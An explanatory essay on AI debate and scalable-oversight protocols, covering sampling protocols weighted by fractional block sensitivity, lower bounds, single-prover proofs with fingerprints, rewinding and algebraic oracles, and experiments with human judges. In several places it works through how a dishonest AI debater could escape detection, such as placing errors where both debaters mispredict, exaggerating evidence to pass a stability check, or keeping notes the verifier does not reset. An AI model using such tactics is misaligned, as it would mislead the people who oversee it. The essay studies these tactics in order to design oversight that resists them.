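
- Choose a weight t_i ≥ 0 for every sub-claim i.
- In each sensitive block, the weights must add up to at least 1.
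- Make the total weight, Σ t_i, as small as possible.

A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers and zero on the other 33 meets these conditions, and the total is again 66/17. The total for a solution to the first problem can never exceed the total for a solution to the second, so the equal totals prove that both solutions are optimal.

The first problem gives Alice's best way to hide errors, which is to draw a block with probability proportional to w_B. Each sub-claim is then wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. The dual gives Bob's best way to look for errors, which is to draw a sub-claim with probability proportional to t_i. His draw then lands in any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ.

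*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (Ben-David, Hatami and Tal, 2016) calls the two problems packing and hitting, and compares them with versions that allow only whole numbers. In the drug example, the whole-number hitting problem is to find the fewest papers an expert must examine to be certain of catching a lie. The answer is 50, because any 17 of the 66 could be the wrong ones. An expert who accepts a 1% chance of missing the lie needs only 16 random checks.

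The mathematics is older than its use in debate. According to *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026), fractional block sensitivity comes from work by Tal in 2013 and by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan in 2016. In 2008, Aaronson had already defined a closely related quantity, the average number of questions a randomised verifier needs to ask.

### How the protocol uses the weights

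The protocol fixes a limit on ρ and a number of levels, d, in advance. One run goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims and answers all of them. If the program that combines the answers doesn't reproduce her answer to the claim, she loses.
3. Bob solves the dual problem. If the total weight exceeds the limit on ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t_i/Σ t_j, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim.
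5. After d splits, the human answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Bob uses the weights to check the sub-claims that matter more more often. For example, suppose Alice's argument about caffeine depends on one interpretation of the question and on a majority of nine trials, six of which found a benefit. A wrong interpretation would reverse the conclusion by itself, so it gets a weight of 1. Errors in any two of the six trials would also reverse it, so each of those gets a weight of 1/2. The weights total 4, so Bob checks the interpretation a quarter of the time and each of the six trials an eighth of the time, and he never checks the three trials that Alice counted against her own claim.

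Suppose the current claim is false and Alice's argument has passed steps 2 and 3. Let B be the set of sub-claims that she answered wrongly. Correcting those answers would lead the program to the correct conclusion, reversing hers, so B is a sensitive block and its weights add up to at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.

Alice must then defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies. The debate follows her errors through all d levels with probability at least 1/ρ × 1/ρ × … = ρ⁻ᵈ. When it does, the human's answer contradicts hers.

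An honest Alice wins every time, whichever sub-claims Bob picks, if she can answer every sub-claim and her argument stays within the limit. Li and colleagues show that honesty is a dominant strategy for such questions, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Both guarantees hold for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate limits a dishonest Alice's reward only on average.

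Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on Alice's answers, but he doesn't need to know which of them are wrong, so an obfuscated argument gives Alice no special advantage. In the factoring debate, she claims that none of a thousand intervals contains a factor, so ρ is 1,000. If the limit on ρ is 4, she loses before the search for the factor begins.

Solving the dual problem may still be hard. Symmetry makes it easy when the argument is a majority vote, but 99 sub-claims have about 2⁹⁹ subsets, and a complicated argument could make a large share of them sensitive. The theorem on running time covers only Alice.

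### How the number of checks grows with depth

Suppose Alice's argument has three levels, with 99 sub-claims at each split, and ρ is at most 4. The full tree ends in 99³ = 970,299 questions for the human. In one run of the protocol, the human answers only one question, and the run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. The chance that k independent runs all miss the lie is at most (63/64)ᵏ, which falls below 1% when k is 293.

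If each answer takes an expert ten minutes, 293 answers take about 49 hours, while answering every question in the tree would take about 80 working years. The runs also require fairly little work from Alice, who answers 297 sub-claims in each, or about 87,000 across all 293.

The savings depend heavily on ρ, because the number of runs grows as its cube:

| What Alice reports at each split | ρ, rounded up | Minimum chance that one run catches a lie | Runs for a 99% chance |
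|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 support a majority claim | 2 | 1 in 8 | 35 |
| 66 of 99 support a majority claim | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 56 of 99 support a majority claim | 8 | 1 in 512 | 2,356 |
| 50 of 99 support a majority claim | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

When every sub-claim must be true, random runs require more than four times as many human answers as the tree has questions, because they keep repeating questions. Asking every question once would be better.

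Extra levels make an argument more fragile, even if each split looks robust. Suppose six of nine reviews favour a drug, and each of those six relies on six of nine trials. Alice can reverse the result by getting two trials wrong in each of two reviews, which is four errors among 36 supporting trials. Each split has a ρ of 3, so the two levels together have a ρ of 9. If she pooled all 81 trials in one vote with the same two-to-one margin, about a quarter of the supporting trials would have to be wrong, and ρ would be about 4. But she would have to answer 81 sub-claims at once instead of nine at a time.

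Barnes described this trade-off between stability and compactness in the discussion under the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She argued that the important measure is how quickly exploring the tree produces evidence about which debater is dishonest. In this protocol, that rate is at least ρ⁻ᵈ per human answer.

A developer who uses debate for training doesn't have to repeat each debate 293 times. If Alice gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, she gets 1 by being honest and may average about 0.97 by lying. This difference favors honesty, but it is so small that training may need many debates to pick it up.

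Mistakes in Alice's predictions make it harder to tell whether she is honest. Suppose an honest Alice mispredicts the human's answer to 1% of the final questions. Over 293 runs, she has about a 95% chance of at least one mismatch, so a rule that rejects her after a single mismatch would reject most true claims. The verifier would instead have to distinguish her 1% mismatch rate from the 1.6% that a liar might show, and a standard statistical test needs roughly 8,500 answers to do that with a 1% chance of error either way.

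### Why no checker can do much better

For the lower bound, Li and colleagues consider a tree in which every final question is different, every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the human's answers make the main claim true. They allow a checker to see the whole tree, communicate with Alice without limit, and choose each question based on earlier answers. The checker's only restriction is that it can ask the oracle at most m questions.

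The proof constructs a second set of human answers that makes the main claim false but looks almost the same to the checker:

1. Work out how likely the checker is to ask each final question when the claim is true. These probabilities add up to at most m.
2. Let R be the fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree, treated as one function of the human's answers. Draw a sensitive block at random, using the weights w_B from the first linear program. Each question lies in the block with probability at most 1/R, so the checker asks at most m/R questions inside the block on average. At least one block does no worse than this average.
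3. Reverse the human's answers in that block and leave the others alone. The main claim is now false. A dishonest Alice behaves exactly as she did when it was true, so the checker notices a difference only if it asks a question inside the block. The probability of that is at most m/R.
4. Show that R is at least ρᵈ. However the checker divides its questions among the main branches of the tree, some sensitive block of branches receives at most a 1/ρ share of them. Inside each of those branches, some block again receives at most a 1/ρ share of that branch's questions, and so on for d levels.

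A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both situations must therefore ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 1% chance of error, the minimum is 63 questions. The protocol's 293 runs use fewer than five times that many questions, and the ratio stays the same for deeper trees with the same chance of error.

The bound holds only if the final questions are different. If checking each of a claim's 99 sub-claims meant asking the human the same question, one answer would settle them all.

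This lower bound applies to every tree that meets the conditions, whereas lower bounds in complexity theory often show only that some unusually hard case exists. Li and colleagues therefore call their protocol instance-optimal. The upper and lower bounds are closest when every split has the same ρ.

### Who pays for the checks

In the one-query protocol, only the verifier's questions take human time, because the debaters predict the answers. The lower bound counts questions differently. Li and colleagues combine an honest Bob and the judge into one checker, so m includes the questions of both. This strengthens their theorem, since an honest Bob's help can only make the judge's task easier. But it also means that a person may have to answer fewer than 63 questions.

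Li and colleagues say in a footnote that doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree with a single human query. The debaters would then need time proportional to qᵈ, which they consider infeasible in most cases. It would be feasible for the tree with 970,299 questions, since Alice could write out her predictions in under three hours at 100 a second. With six levels instead of three, she would have to write about 940 billion predictions, which would take nearly 300 years.

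A developer might be able to save human time without having the debaters write out the tree. Bob could run the sampling protocol 293 times, predict the human's answer at the end of each run, and ask the human only if his prediction contradicted Alice's answer. If both debaters predicted perfectly, the human would answer no questions when Alice was honest, and one question would be enough to expose her if she lied. The lower bound would still hold, because it counts Bob's 293 predictions as questions to the oracle.

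Random mistakes by Bob would do little harm. If he wrongly disputed 1% of Alice's sound answers, he would send about three of them to the human in 293 runs. The human would confirm each one, which would take half an hour in total. If he overlooked 1% of her errors, his chance of catching a lie would hardly change.

As in the one-query protocol, mistakes that Bob shares with Alice are a bigger problem. If Alice places all her errors where both mispredict the human, Bob never disputes them, and the guarantee of ρ⁻ᵈ disappears because it depends on a human answering every final question. The developer could again add random checks, sending a tenth of the final questions to the human whatever Bob predicts. This would take about 29 answers in 293 runs, but these answers alone guarantee only about a 37% chance of catching a lie.

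Bob may also be able to judge sub-claims higher in the tree. The lower bound assumes a checker that can learn about the human's answers only by asking questions or listening to Alice, but a real Bob can also use what he learned in training. If he could recognise a false sub-claim at two of the three levels and had to guess only at the third, one run would catch a lie with probability 1/4 instead of 1/64. The protocol would have to let him choose freely, but this wouldn't hurt an honest Alice who can defend every sub-claim.

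Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could get past their lower bound by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. A protocol could also get past it by assuming more about human judgement than black-box access, as Chen and colleagues do when they give the oracle an algebraic structure.

The count of questions also leaves out the work of checking how Alice splits a claim. The program that combines her answers may reject a split that is hard to verify, and Li and colleagues require that people can easily confirm the validity of the splits it accepts. If a person had to check the splits during the debate, a three-level run could need three judgements in addition to the final answer.

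### True claims with only fragile arguments

An argument with a ρ above the limit loses before anyone checks whether its sub-claims are true. Raising the limit would admit more arguments but require more checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend a similar restriction in prover-estimator debate by arguing that their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind. They add that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends precisely on many imprecise judgements. Alice needs only one stable argument, so the rule encourages her to look for one.

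Alice may have no stable argument for some true claims, such as those whose proofs need every step. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Barnes thought it was easy to find things that debaters know but can't defend with a compact, stable argument, though such cases might be rare. She cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without supervision. But she also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her own experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

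Extra evidence doesn't always reduce ρ. Suppose Alice has two separate ten-step proofs of the same claim, and either would be enough. If the claim is false, each proof contains an error, but a check of one random step may have only a one-in-ten chance of finding one, so ρ stays at 10. A second proof protects well against accidental errors, but ρ describes the worst case, in which Alice puts one error in each proof.

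Irving pointed out in the same discussion that an algebraic technique can always produce plenty of independent evidence. The technique extends the problem to a much larger set of related values, so that an error shows up in many places. But Alice may not know those values. Li and colleagues avoid this by requiring an honest Alice to be able to answer every sub-claim in her argument.

The stability rule can also reward exaggeration. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support the drug, and 50 of them do. If she reports this honestly, ρ is 50 and she loses at once under a limit of 4. If she falsely reports 66 supporting papers, she passes the stability check. Bob then picks one of the 66, and since 50 of them do support the drug, she wins 76% of the time. If she instead claimed that most papers don't support the drug and falsely reported 66 that don't, she would win 74% of the time,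 so the protocol barely favours the right answer on this question.

The theorems don't rule this out, because they guarantee a win for honesty only if Alice has an argument within the limit. Repeating the check 16 times would reduce an exaggerating Alice's chance of winning to about 1%, but an honest Alice would still lose. A developer could instead let Alice decline to answer for a reward of zero and increase the penalty when the human contradicts her. With a reward of 1 for winning and a penalty of 4 for losing, her average reward for exaggerating would be about −0.2, so she would do better to decline. In a debate with three levels, a lie may be caught in only one run in 64, so the penalty would have to be more than 63 times the reward. An honest Alice who mispredicted the human once would then lose all her rewards from 63 successful debates.

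## Whether one AI can replace two debaters

In the protocol Li and colleagues built, Bob draws sub-claims at random and never needs to know which are wrong, so a program could do his job. If programs could replace Bob in general, a developer would no longer have to train an honest opponent or worry that it shares Alice's mistakes.

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied **interactive proofs**, in which a single powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier of a claim by answering the verifier's questions. The verifier should catch a false claim however the prover lies. Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs can solve every problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate can solve with two debaters. Chen and colleagues ask whether one prover is also enough when the computation depends on human judgement.

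### Why the classical proofs fail

The proof of Shamir's theorem turns logic into algebra. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions give the right results for 0 and 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. Alice can therefore summarise an enormous number of cases in one polynomial, and the verifier can test her summary at a random number. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so if the verifier picks from a trillion numbers, a false summary has at most a one in ten billion chance of passing.

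At the end, the verifier must calculate the value of the original formula at the random numbers it picked. This is easy if the formula contains only "and", "or" and "not". But suppose it also contains an expert's answer to "Does study x have a clear methodological flaw?", where x is one of the 400 caffeine studies, each identified by nine binary digits. The verifier would need the expert's opinion of a study whose first digit is, say, 417,206 instead of 0 or 1. No such study exists, and nobody has a formula for the expert's judgement that could supply a value.

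A result **relativises** if it still holds when all parties can call the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Shamir's theorem doesn't relativise. In *The need to relativise in debate*, a post from June 2025, Irving and Simon Marshall argue that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because people can answer questions but nobody can rewrite human judgement as equations. They offer this as a heuristic, and it matters less when the verifier is a program instead of a person. Debate meets the requirement because the debaters narrow their dispute to a question that someone could put to the human.

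### One wrong answer among 1,200

A cleverer method of proof might avoid the algebra, but a simple argument shows that no method can work for every computation.

Suppose a claim is true only if an expert would say yes to all 1,200 questions in a review. The verifier asks the expert at most m questions, and it always accepts when the claim is true and Alice is honest. The questions' chances of being asked add up to at most m, so at least one question has a chance of no more than m/1,200 of being asked. Now suppose the expert would say no to that question alone, and Alice behaves exactly as she would if every answer were yes. Unless the verifier asks that question, it sees exactly what it would see for a true claim, so it accepts.

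To catch the lie 95% of the time, the verifier must ask at least 1,140 of the 1,200 questions. At ten minutes each, that takes 190 hours, and asking all of them would take only 200. More conversation with Alice doesn't help, since she can keep talking as if the answer were yes.

Chen and colleagues cite a formal version of this limit by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who used an oracle that gives random answers. That result also rules out short proofs that are secure only against provers with limited computing power, which cryptography usually uses to get around such limits. A single-prover protocol therefore needs an extra assumption about either the computation or the oracle.

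### When a lie needs many wrong answers

The first assumption is that the computation is **ε-robust**, meaning that its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To reach a false conclusion, Alice then has to falsify more than that fraction. (Such a computation has a fractional block sensitivity of at most 1/ε.)

Suppose a false conclusion in the caffeine review requires at least 5% of the answers to be wrong, which is 60 of the 1,200. Each random check then has at most a 95% chance of landing on a correct answer, so the chance that 59 checks find no error is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The expert therefore has about a 95% chance or better of finding an error in just under ten hours of work. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the review, so 59 would also be enough for 120,000 answers.

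Alice must commit to all her answers before the verifier picks which ones to check. Otherwise she could answer the 59 questions truthfully and still announce a false result. In the caffeine review, she can simply hand over the whole list, and a computer can rerun the statistics on it. Longer computations need more machinery, and the cryptographic protocol of Chen and colleagues handles them as follows:

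1. Alice runs the computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. She sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which stops her from changing it later.
2. She proves that the record behind the fingerprint leads to her conclusion. Human answers are now ordinary data in the record, so a standard proof for ordinary computations works here.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, along with proof that they match the fingerprint.
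4. The verifier puts those questions to the human and rejects if any answer differs.

With ε at 5%, this means 40 checks, which miss the errors about 13% of the time. Running more checks reduces the risk.

Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that use no cryptography. Both rely on proofs in which the verifier reads a few entries of a long record and rejects if the record is far from any valid one. The simpler protocol works only if no question depends on an earlier answer. The other handles questions that come in d levels, each depending on answers from earlier levels. The verifier runs a separate proof for each level, so the number of questions the human must answer grows roughly in proportion to d.

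*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with resetting the debater to a saved state, which a developer can do to an AI model but not to a person. The verifier saves Alice's state once she has fixed her record, asks her for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. Alice can't adjust an answer to fit earlier ones because she has no memory of giving them. The guarantee fails if she can keep notes anywhere the verifier doesn't reset.

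The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. In it, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of oracle answers in the full computation, and D is the length of the computation's longest chain of steps.

| Protocol for robust computations | Human questions | Verifier's running time | Which cheating provers it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of questions | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | All |
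| Questions in d levels | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | All |
| Cryptographic fingerprint | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Those that can't break the cryptography |
| Rewinding | 1/ε | 1/ε + n, after reading the program once | Those the verifier can fully reset |

The running times measure computer time. They matter in the first two rows because, for a fixed ε, the verifier's work grows in proportion to the number of answers in the full computation.

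### A test with a machine as the oracle

Guan and colleagues tested rewinding with the kind of judge used in the 2018 experiment on handwritten digits. Their oracle was a classifier that takes six pixels of an image and outputs whether it would label the image as a given digit. The computation took a majority vote of the classifier's outputs on 256 to 67 million random six-pixel views of one image, and the prover had to convince the verifier of the result.

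The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle queries at every size, and its chance of accepting a false result was about one in a trillion. At the largest size, running the whole vote took 840,000 times as many queries. The verifier also finished in about an eighth of the time the vote took, though the prover took about 60 times as long as the vote.

In the experiment, the number of checks stayed flat as the computation grew, but the task was unusually favourable. A typical vote could tolerate errors in about 30% of its answers, partly because Guan and colleagues selected images for which the smallest vote was correct and could tolerate errors in at least an eighth of its answers. If a computation could tolerate errors in only 5%, the same level of certainty would take about 555 queries. A classifier can easily answer that many, but an expert who needs ten minutes per answer would take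 more than 90 hours.

### How robust is human judgement?

Chen and colleagues think it's natural to assume that human judgement is robust, since they see little meaning in fragile conclusions. But many tasks that developers care about aren't robust.

Their own opening example is a long contract in which every passage must be correct. If one of 300 clauses is dangerous, Alice has to lie about only one answer, and the verifier must check 285 clauses to find it with 95% probability. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. The same problem arises there, because a single email might decide the case.

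Taking a majority vote among several people protects against accidental mistakes, but it doesn't make the contract robust against Alice. If five people judge each of the 300 clauses, she needs to falsify three answers out of 1,500, or 0.2% instead of 0.33%. A verifier that samples answers at random would now have to check about 950 of them, more than three times as many as before. Redundancy helps only if it forces Alice to spread her lies widely, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalise this condition.

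Even a clear majority can be fragile by this measure, because ε is a fraction of all the answers, many of which may not affect the result. Suppose 100 of the 400 caffeine studies qualify for the review, and 60 of those found no benefit. To make it seem that most found a benefit, Alice can wrongly exclude 21 of the 60, which takes one false judgement per study. Those 21 judgements are 1.75% of the 1,200 answers, so finding an error with 95% probability takes 170 checks, or about 28 hours. Li and colleagues' protocol would check the influential answers more often.

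An early mistake can also change every later question. Suppose the first step of the plan is to decide whether studies of energy drinks count as studies of caffeine, and the next is to search for papers accordingly. If Alice gets the first step wrong and everything else right, she has made only one error under the definition of robustness, even though she has reviewed the wrong set of papers. A plan that starts with a question of interpretation is therefore unlikely to be robust unless the conclusion holds under either interpretation.

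A developer who overestimates robustness may accept false claims. Prover-estimator debate stays safe when an argument is unstable, but the single-prover protocols are guaranteed to catch lies only if the computation is robust. If the developer assumes that 5% of the answers must be wrong to change the result, but one is enough, 59 checks have about a 5% chance of finding the wrong answer.

Robustness does make honest mistakes easier to tolerate. If an honest Alice mispredicts 1% of the expert's answers, her conclusion is still right, but 59 checks will turn up at least one mismatch about 45% of the time. The verifier can instead make 181 checks and allow up to four mismatches. The chance of wrongly rejecting an Alice with a 1% error rate is then below 5%, and so is the chance of wrongly accepting one with a 5% error rate. The 181 checks take about 30 hours of expert time.

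### One question to an algebraic oracle

The second assumption is about the oracle, so the computation can still be as fragile as the contract review. Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial and that the verifier can ask for its value at any point. This provides what the classical proofs were missing, and the verifier then needs only one query.

Alice encodes her list of questions as a polynomial G, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second and so on. She encodes the answers as a polynomial F and commits to both. After she proves that these questions and answers lead to her conclusion, the verifier picks a random number u and asks her for G(u) and F(u). It then queries the oracle once, on G(u), and checks that the answer is F(u).

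If even one of her answers is false, F differs from the correct polynomial. For a million questions and an oracle of degree 1,000, the two agree at no more than about a billion points. If the verifier picks u from 2¹²⁸ numbers, the chance of picking one of those points is less than one in 10²⁹. The verifier's running time is roughly proportional to the length of the input, but the guarantee again holds only against provers that can't break the cryptography.

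Humans would struggle to judge G(u) because it is almost always a random element of the number system, like a study whose first digit is 417,206, rather than a real question. A database can supply a value there because a standard formula extends any table of answers to a low-degree polynomial, but that value is a weighted sum of every entry in the table. Even for questions 30 bits long, shorter than four typed characters, working out the reply to one query would take more than a billion human answers. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, and their examples of low-degree oracles are databases, not people.

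### What Bob contributes

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) offers a way to use one prover without assuming robustness or algebraic structure. The human digitally signs each answer, and Alice builds her proof from the signed answers. The verifier can check the signatures without asking the human anything, but it has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret.

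Alice can't sign her own predictions, so a person still has to answer all 1,200 questions before she can prove anything about the caffeine review. Signatures are more useful for answers that already exist or that many proofs can share, such as a laboratory's test results.

In debate, Bob searches for the error and the human only has to confirm it. This works as well for the contract as for a majority vote, because Bob needs to point to only one false answer.

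Bob doesn't have to be very reliable to be useful. If one of the 1,200 answers is false and Bob finds and reports it in only one debate out of ten, he still catches it more often than 59 random checks would, and he uses one human answer instead of 59. But random checks don't depend on Bob. When at least 5% of the answers are false, 59 checks will usually find a false one even if Bob is helping Alice hide them. A developer could therefore rely on Bob to find isolated errors and use random checks to find widespread errors that both models share.

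## What one reliable human answer costs

In the caffeine review, one expert takes ten minutes to judge that study 217 has a clear methodological flaw, and that judgment settles the debate. A second expert might have disagreed. The winner would then depend on which expert the verifier asked, and Alice could lose even though she correctly predicted what most experts think. The one-query protocol avoids this problem by relying on the assumption that the same question always gets the same answer. Without that assumption, a single query may take hundreds of people, and some mistakes remain no matter how many people answer.

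### Debating a probability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a version of doubly-efficient debate for judges whose answers vary. Each question has a fixed probability that a human says yes, such as the share of experts who would. The program's output then varies too. Alice claims that it is "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, and if she is wrong, it is "yes" less than a third of the time. The debate goes through the program step by step:

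1. When the program calls for a human answer, Alice states the probability that a human would say yes.
2. The debaters draw the answer together. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the answer is "yes" if the result is at most Alice's probability.
3. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The verifier then puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure.
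4. If Bob never objects, the drawn answers determine the program's output, and Alice wins if it is "yes".

Suppose Alice says there is a 75% chance that an expert would find a flaw in study 217. She picks 0.62 and Bob picks 0.81, which add up to 1.43. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the answer is "yes". If Alice drew the answer alone, she could state an honest probability and then always choose the answer that suited her. When they draw it jointly, the result is random as long as one of them picks at random.

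Alice could still cheat by slightly exaggerating a large number of probabilities. The theorem therefore requires the program M to be **K-Lipschitz**. If O is the human oracle and O′ is any other oracle, this means that

max_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|,

where x is the program's input and z is a question to the oracle. In other words, if no human probability changes by more than one percentage point, the program's chance of outputting "yes" changes by less than K points.

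If the program picks one study at random and outputs an expert's answer about it, K is about 1. If it takes a majority vote over nine questions on which experts are evenly split, K is about 2.5. If it checks that 300 contract clauses are all safe, K can be as high as 300, because small doubts about each clause add up.

The verifier makes O(K²) human queries and reaches the right verdict at least 60% of the time. For a fixed K, the number of queries doesn't grow with the length of the program, but the published protocol still requires 192d² ln 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. With K at 1, that is about 20 million answers to one disputed question, which would take more than 1,600 working years at ten minutes each.

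Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't choose these constants for practical use, and they advise readers to trust the different ones in their computer-checked version. The number of answers is so high mainly because the verifier checks Alice's probability to within a sixth of a percentage point. The proof also uses a fairly loose statistical bound. Hoeffding's inequality is sharper and gives the same guarantee with a sixth as many answers, which is still more than three million.

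### How many people to ask

If n people answer a yes-or-no question independently, Hoeffding's inequality says that the share who say yes will differ from the true probability of a yes by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). By this bound, estimating the true probability within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.1²) answers, which rounds up to 185. Estimating it within 0.05 requires 738. At ten minutes per answer, 185 answers take about 31 hours and 738 take about 123 hours.

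A margin of 0.05 may be good enough when K is 1. Suppose the verifier accepts Alice's probability if it is within 0.05 of the estimate. Alice can then exaggerate by about 0.1 before Bob has a reliable objection, which raises a false claim's chance of winning from a third to about 43%. If the sampling also has a 5% chance of error, a false claim wins at most 46% of the time and a true one at least 63%. This rough calculation assumes that both debaters predict the human probabilities exactly.

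The caffeine review contains 1,200 judgements, so using 738 answers to settle one of them saves less than 40% of the work. Running the whole review would also separate true claims from false ones better than the protocol does. The protocol is more useful for a review with 120,000 judgements, which would still need only 738 answers if K stayed at 1. The protocol also takes no human time when Bob has nothing to dispute.

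The answers have to be independent, so asking one expert 185 times won't work. Even different experts' answers may be correlated, because they may have learned from the same textbooks. If every pair of answers has a correlation of 0.05, 185 of them are only as informative as about 18 independent ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues more broadly that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

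A protocol may not need the exact probability. If it only needs to know what most experts think, the number of people to ask depends on how much they agree:

| Experts who share the majority view | Answers for a 95% chance of finding it | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 30 minutes |
| 75% | 9 | 1.5 hours |
| 60% | about 65 | about 11 hours |
| 55% | about 270 | about 45 hours |

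### When most people are wrong

Asking more experts helps only if most of them are right. Suppose 60% of experts overlook the flaw in study 217 because its control group looks normal. A single expert is wrong 60% of the time, but a majority vote of 65 experts is wrong 95% of the time. The protocol for varying answers has the same weakness, because Alice can truthfully say that 60% of experts would see no flaw, and the verifier will confirm it.

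Voting over many answers tends to cancel out random errors, such as misreading a number, but not systematic errors, so it gives no protection against debaters who steer the argument towards them.

Irving takes up this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose a rule that rejects up to that fraction of questions. Whenever the verifier asks the human a question that the rule rejects, Bob can replace the answer with any other he likes.

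Bob can therefore imitate the worst set of human errors that the assumption allows. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds under every such set. If ε is 1% and the relevant questions are the 1,200 in the caffeine review, Bob can change 12 answers. If 55 of 100 qualifying studies found a benefit, he can get 11 of those 55 excluded, which leaves 44 against 45, and Alice loses even if the experts made no mistakes.

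It is hard to decide which questions the 1% should be measured on. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally answer from those trained debaters would ask them. People might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters who want to exploit them take nearly all their questions from that 1%.

If the limit on Bob applies to ordinary questions, he can reject all of these. But he can also reject every question about caffeine trials, since they make up far less than 1% of what people ask, and then an honest Alice can't win either. A reader of Irving's post raised a similar objection. If the limit applies instead to the questions that come up in debates, Bob may not be able to reject enough of them to cover the human's mistakes.

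Bob's rule also has to classify every possible question, so he can't write it out in full. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once Bob has seen the main question. The verifier asks Cliff whether to reject each question and resets him every time, as it does with Alice in the rewinding protocol. It also tests him on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. None of this takes human time, but Cliff would have to work out in advance where people are likely to go wrong, which could be very hard.

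Choosing ε does take human time. Irving told the reader who asked how to set it that teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. To show with 95% confidence that ordinary answers are wrong less than 1% of the time, a team would have to check about 300 of them and find no errors. If each check took a day, that would be more than a year's work. Irving also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lowering it slightly. He admits this isn't a great option, because it bases a safety limit on convenience.

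### Judges who trust the model

People may also favour an answer because they know an AI system gave it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested this in two studies in *Confirmation bias*, a July 2025 preprint. The participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

The first study recruited 192 people online to answer difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after talking to the model. Half of them first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers. They did better than the rest on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. Since the model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, an average loss one-third as large on the other questions would cancel the gain.

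In the second study, participants researched GPT-4's long answers online, and one group had research guidance from the model. After spending this extra time, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and others, in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This might be because they talked longer about harder questions. But people could also have done better with the model simply by answering what they knew and trusting it on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

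Neither study tested a debate in which two sides respond to each other. In a debate between copies of one model, the judge also doesn't need to know which answer the model prefers. Recchia and colleagues consider this better for avoiding confirmation bias. A developer could lose this advantage by showing the judge the model's own answer first.

### Human judging in 2023 and 2024

Two experiments give an idea of how much work human judging takes. Both hid a science-fiction story from the judge and let the debaters show verified quotations from it. Both also compared debate with **consultancy**, in which one expert argues alone for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

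Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hired 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people judge debates between GPT-4-Turbo debaters.

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
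|---|---|---|
| Debaters in the main comparison | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Judges | Drawn from the 19 participants | 21, selected from 30 |
| Verdicts | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | 953 in the test phase |
| Length | About 1,000 words on average; the judge decided when to stop | Three rounds, at most 900 words |
| Accuracy with debate | 84% | 88% |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 74% | 78% |

Khan and colleagues report more than a thousand hours of judging, and they collected 6,476 verdicts over the whole project. If the hours cover all the verdicts, each took a little over nine minutes. That is about the same as the ten minutes assumed for one expert answer in the caffeine review, but here each verdict covered a whole debate about a short story.

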